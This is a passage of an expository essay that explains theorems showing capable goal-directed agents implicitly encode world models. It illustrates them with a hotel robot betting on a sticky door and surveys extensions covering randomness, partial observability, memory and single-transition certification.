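They used simpler bets than the ones in the proof. The agent chooses between betting on n successes in a row and betting on k failures in a row. For our door, ten openings in a row have a probability of about 0.028. Two failures in a row are more likely, at 0.09, and three are slightly less likely, at 0.027. An optimal agent therefore switches from failures to successes at k = 3. Using 2.5, the midpoint between 2 and 3, as the exponent and solving p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^2.5 gives an estimate of about 0.72 for p, the probability that the door opens.

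The table gives the average difference between the extracted probabilities and the true ones.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error, but going beyond a depth of 50 helped little. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent trained on 500 steps had tried each only about five times on average. Testing an agent with deeper goals can measure its estimates more precisely but can't make them more accurate.

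Richens and colleagues also compared agents by the greatest depth at which their average failure rate was at most 4 per cent. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that depth. Every agent they tested failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough.

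However, each of these agents had an explicit model. The agent counted the results of its random steps, estimated the probabilities and used them to work out which side of a bet to take. The extraction algorithm had access only to the agent's choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the algorithm, but the experiment doesn't test the more striking claim that an agent trained without a model will acquire one.

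### Agents with a model inside

The contrast with explicit models helps decide what "contain" means in the theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes two kinds of predictive model. One predicts what the agent will observe next, such as the next camera image. The other compresses the observations into a smaller internal state and predicts how that state will change. An agent can use either kind to compare plans before acting, or to produce simulated experience for training a policy.

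Suppose the hotel robot has a model of this sort, with an entry for the sticky door. An engineer can look up the entry, find 0.7, change it to 0.2 and see whether the robot starts using the back entrance. If it does, the entry guides its behaviour. Having an explicit model doesn't make an agent competent, because the model may be inaccurate or the planner may use it badly.

A policy without an explicit model may have no such entry. We then have to work out the value 0.7 from the robot's responses to many goals. With 20 states and five actions, we would have to test 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Using ten-push bets, each combination would take up to 11 questions, or about four if we find k by repeatedly halving its range. That is manageable here but not feasible for a robot with a camera, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

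Zhu writes that an agent can learn a policy without explicitly modelling the world, but that it often has to capture relevant aspects of the environment implicitly to make effective decisions. Agents that meet the theorem's conditions always have to do this.

### Coin tosses and blindfolds

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption but requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide every bet wins half of them, and no agent can win more than all of them, so the robot's failure rate never exceeds one half, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door. For agents with a failure rate below one half, Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of tries.

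Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to master only bets between a run of successes and a run of failures, like those in the experiment. For agents that don't choose at random, the error from these bets shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than the general bound in Theorem 1.

The more surprising extension covers agents that can't see which state they are in. Cifuentes proves that even if every place in the hotel gives the robot's sensors the same reading, the robot's choices must still reveal the true probability for the door, provided that it does well at goals about the door. The robot can win its bets by turning the right way at the start and then wandering at random, since it will eventually push the door ten times. It needs the right odds, but it doesn't need to know where it is or be able to tell whether it has achieved a goal.

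Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and considers instead goals that concern only what the agent observes. If all states look alike, the transition probabilities don't affect how hard such a goal is to achieve. The best policy then doesn't depend on the door, so nothing can be recovered from it. Cifuentes also suspects that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, because wandering at random would then be a bad strategy.

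The blindfolded robot shows that the theorem requires little connection between an agent and its surroundings. The robot's policy fits a door that it can never detect. A designer or training could have built the right odds into the policy, but if someone oiled the hinges, the robot would have no way to observe the change.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) ties the agent's task more closely to its observations. The agent bets on what it will observe if it carries out a given series of actions, and it only has to do well on average. Yes-or-no bets don't generally reveal how likely an observation is. A robot should bet "yes" on seeing a towel trolley round the corner whether the chance is 60 per cent or 90 per cent.

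Nayebi recovers the probability by letting the agent choose between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the bet to a 50 per cent lottery but not to a 70 per cent one, its estimate lies between those two figures. Offering more lotteries with chances in that range narrows it further.

These lotteries also show that Theorem 2 supports a weaker claim about foresight than it first seems to. A robot could choose between a 50 per cent lottery and the chance that one push will open the door, which is settled at the next step. Enough such choices would reveal the door's probability without any long-term goals. The long sequences in Theorem 1 are one way to make an agent compare a probability with a fixed standard. Myopic goals fail to reveal the probability because they only make the agent compare actions with each other.

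### When the same silence follows two histories

Nayebi also proves that some agents need memory. Suppose the bell from the book circuit is unreliable, and a robot in the corridor hears nothing. The probability that the book is in room 1 is 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. The robot has to bet on whether it will see the book if it goes into room 1.

A robot whose memory is in different states after the two histories can win 80 per cent of its bets after either one. If its memory is in the same state after both, it has to bet the same way after both and wins only half its bets on average. That is 37.5 per cent fewer than it could win, which is its failure rate. So if a robot's failure rate on such pairs is lower than 37.5 per cent, its memory must be in different states after the two histories.

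As with the Myhill-Nerode theorem, the memory has to keep a distinction only if something later depends on it. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

Nayebi extends the argument to tasks whose hidden conditions change, and concludes that capable agents need lasting internal variables to track those conditions. The paper compares these variables to functional components of emotion. That comparison implies more than the proof establishes, since a single bit like the book circuit's would be enough to track two conditions.

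Nayebi proves that counterfactual questions generally can't be answered from transition probabilities, even perfect ones. Suppose pushing opens the door 70 per cent of the time, and so does pulling. The robot pushes and the door stays shut. Perhaps both actions fail whenever the weather is damp, or perhaps each fails for separate reasons. The two probabilities are the same either way, so they don't determine whether pulling would have worked.

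Richens and colleagues also point out that when two features of the world change together, the transition probabilities usually don't show which causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in its present environment without knowing which is the cause, but it may need that knowledge if someone changes how the environment works. They therefore think adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

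### One door at a time

Theorem 1 assumes a single failure rate for all goals up to a given depth, but real agents do better on some goals than on others. An agent that completes some step only 95 per cent as often as it could will complete 50 repetitions of it only about 8 per cent as often as it could. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state. For any failure rate below 100 per cent, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal unless it is optimal.

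This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which holds at each fixed depth, but it removes one of the theorem's more impressive consequences. Richens and colleagues observe that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an arbitrarily accurate model if that rate holds for deep enough goals. Among the agents Lu and colleagues consider, only optimal ones can maintain a fixed failure rate at every depth.

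Lu and colleagues therefore look for guarantees about single transitions. They have the agent choose between betting on exactly r successes in n tries and betting on exactly r + 1. From the agent's choices, their algorithm calculates a range that should contain the true probability if the agent is competent at this transition. The algorithm certifies the transition if the true probability does lie in that range. When a transition is certified and the failure rate is small, the error in the estimate is at most about 1/(2n) plus a term proportional to the failure rate. In one comparison at a depth of 100, their bound was 0.67 percentage points, while the bound from Theorem 1 was 5.31.

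The check requires knowing the true probability, which Lu and colleagues suggest taking from a simulator or recorded data. This makes the method suitable for auditing an agent before it is deployed, but it can't be used to discover facts about an environment that nobody has measured.

They tried the method in a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door at transitions the algorithm had certified, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent consistently took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and unlock the door. When they told it to write on the paper, it often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiment, these agents planned with explicit models, so the result shows where a known model was reliable.

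### What good choices establish

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they note that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The theorem therefore establishes something close to external knowledge.

A sceptic can imagine a robot that only looks up its moves in an enormous table listing the best first move for every goal. The robot would satisfy the theorem, although the number 0.7 would not appear in any entry and no part of the robot would predict anything. We could still work out 0.7 by comparing entries. So "contain" here means that the policy determines the model, as a list of Othello moves determines the board.

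The theorem does have one advantage over a probe, which may itself have learned some of what researchers credit to the network. The betting algorithm uses only the list of states and actions and the agent's choices. It starts with no information about how the door behaves, so any such information in its output must come from the policy.

Information in this form may be of little use to the agent itself. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on a variety of simple goals could produce an implicit model that supports tasks the agent never practised. They prove that enough information for this would be present. But using it for a new task requires turning a large set of responses to bets into a plan, and the table in our example can't do that.

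Another objection is that the theorem assumes what it sets out to prove. The bets are in effect questions about probabilities, so an agent that answers them all correctly obviously has the right probabilities in some sense. The objection has some force, because the bets are unusual goals. Few people need a robot to make a door open at most six times in ten, for example. But the bets belong to a class of goals that includes ordinary instructions, and an agent that can follow any instruction in the class can handle the bets too. The objection is more serious for an agent that handles ordinary errands well and unusual bets badly, because the theorem does not show that such an agent has a model.

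Richens and colleagues defend their assumption that the agent is competent on the grounds that competence, unlike an internal model, can be measured. This is true for the bets. Exactly one side of each bet wins, so an agent that wins more than half the time must have chosen the better side. But anyone who lets the robot play out the bets can also count how often the door opens. We therefore learn something new from the extraction method only if we already have reason to trust the agent on bets we haven't seen it play.

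### Fitting beliefs to behaviour

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that if a person's preferences between actions obey certain axioms of rationality, we can describe that person as maximising expected utility according to a particular set of probabilities, which count as the person's beliefs. Richens and colleagues may seem to have only done the same for machines.

The two results rest on different assumptions. Savage's axioms require preferences to be consistent, but the beliefs they yield can be false. A robot that always acts as if the door opened nine times in ten could satisfy the axioms perfectly even if that rate were wrong. Theorem 1 assumes a degree of success in the real environment and shows that the agent's world model is approximately true. The robot would lose many bets, so it wouldn't meet that assumption. Richens and colleagues add that we may be able to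 fit a utility function and a world model even to a policy that acts purely at random, which didn't have to learn anything about the world.

Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. An observer who assumed that the agent was sensible, and looked for beliefs that would make its behaviour sensible, could arrive at this model. The model would fit the behaviour very well but provide no information about the real environment.

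The belief maps that Virgo and colleagues ascribe to regulators fall in between, because they depend on whether the regulator actually succeeds, by a standard the observer chooses. In Theorem 1, the observer also chooses the goals and how to divide the world into states and actions. But once those are settled, the agent's responses determine the probabilities to within the error bound, so two observers who divide the world the same way can't reasonably end up with very different models.

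Theorem 1 requires the agent to succeed, so an agent that satisfies it can be only slightly wrong about the door. For mistaken agents, Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, however inaccurate. The same bets then reveal the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. The variant requires less than Savage does, because we need to know only which action the agent takes, not how it would rank all the others.

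But the variant assumes that the agent has a model, which is reasonable for the agents in the experiments because their builders gave them one. If such a robot switches sides at k = 9 in the ten-push bets, we can say it overestimates how easily the door opens, and confirm this by looking at the number it plans with. If we don't know how a robot chooses, the same switch might come from a wrong estimate of how easily the door opens or from a faulty way of choosing between bets, and its choices alone may not show which.
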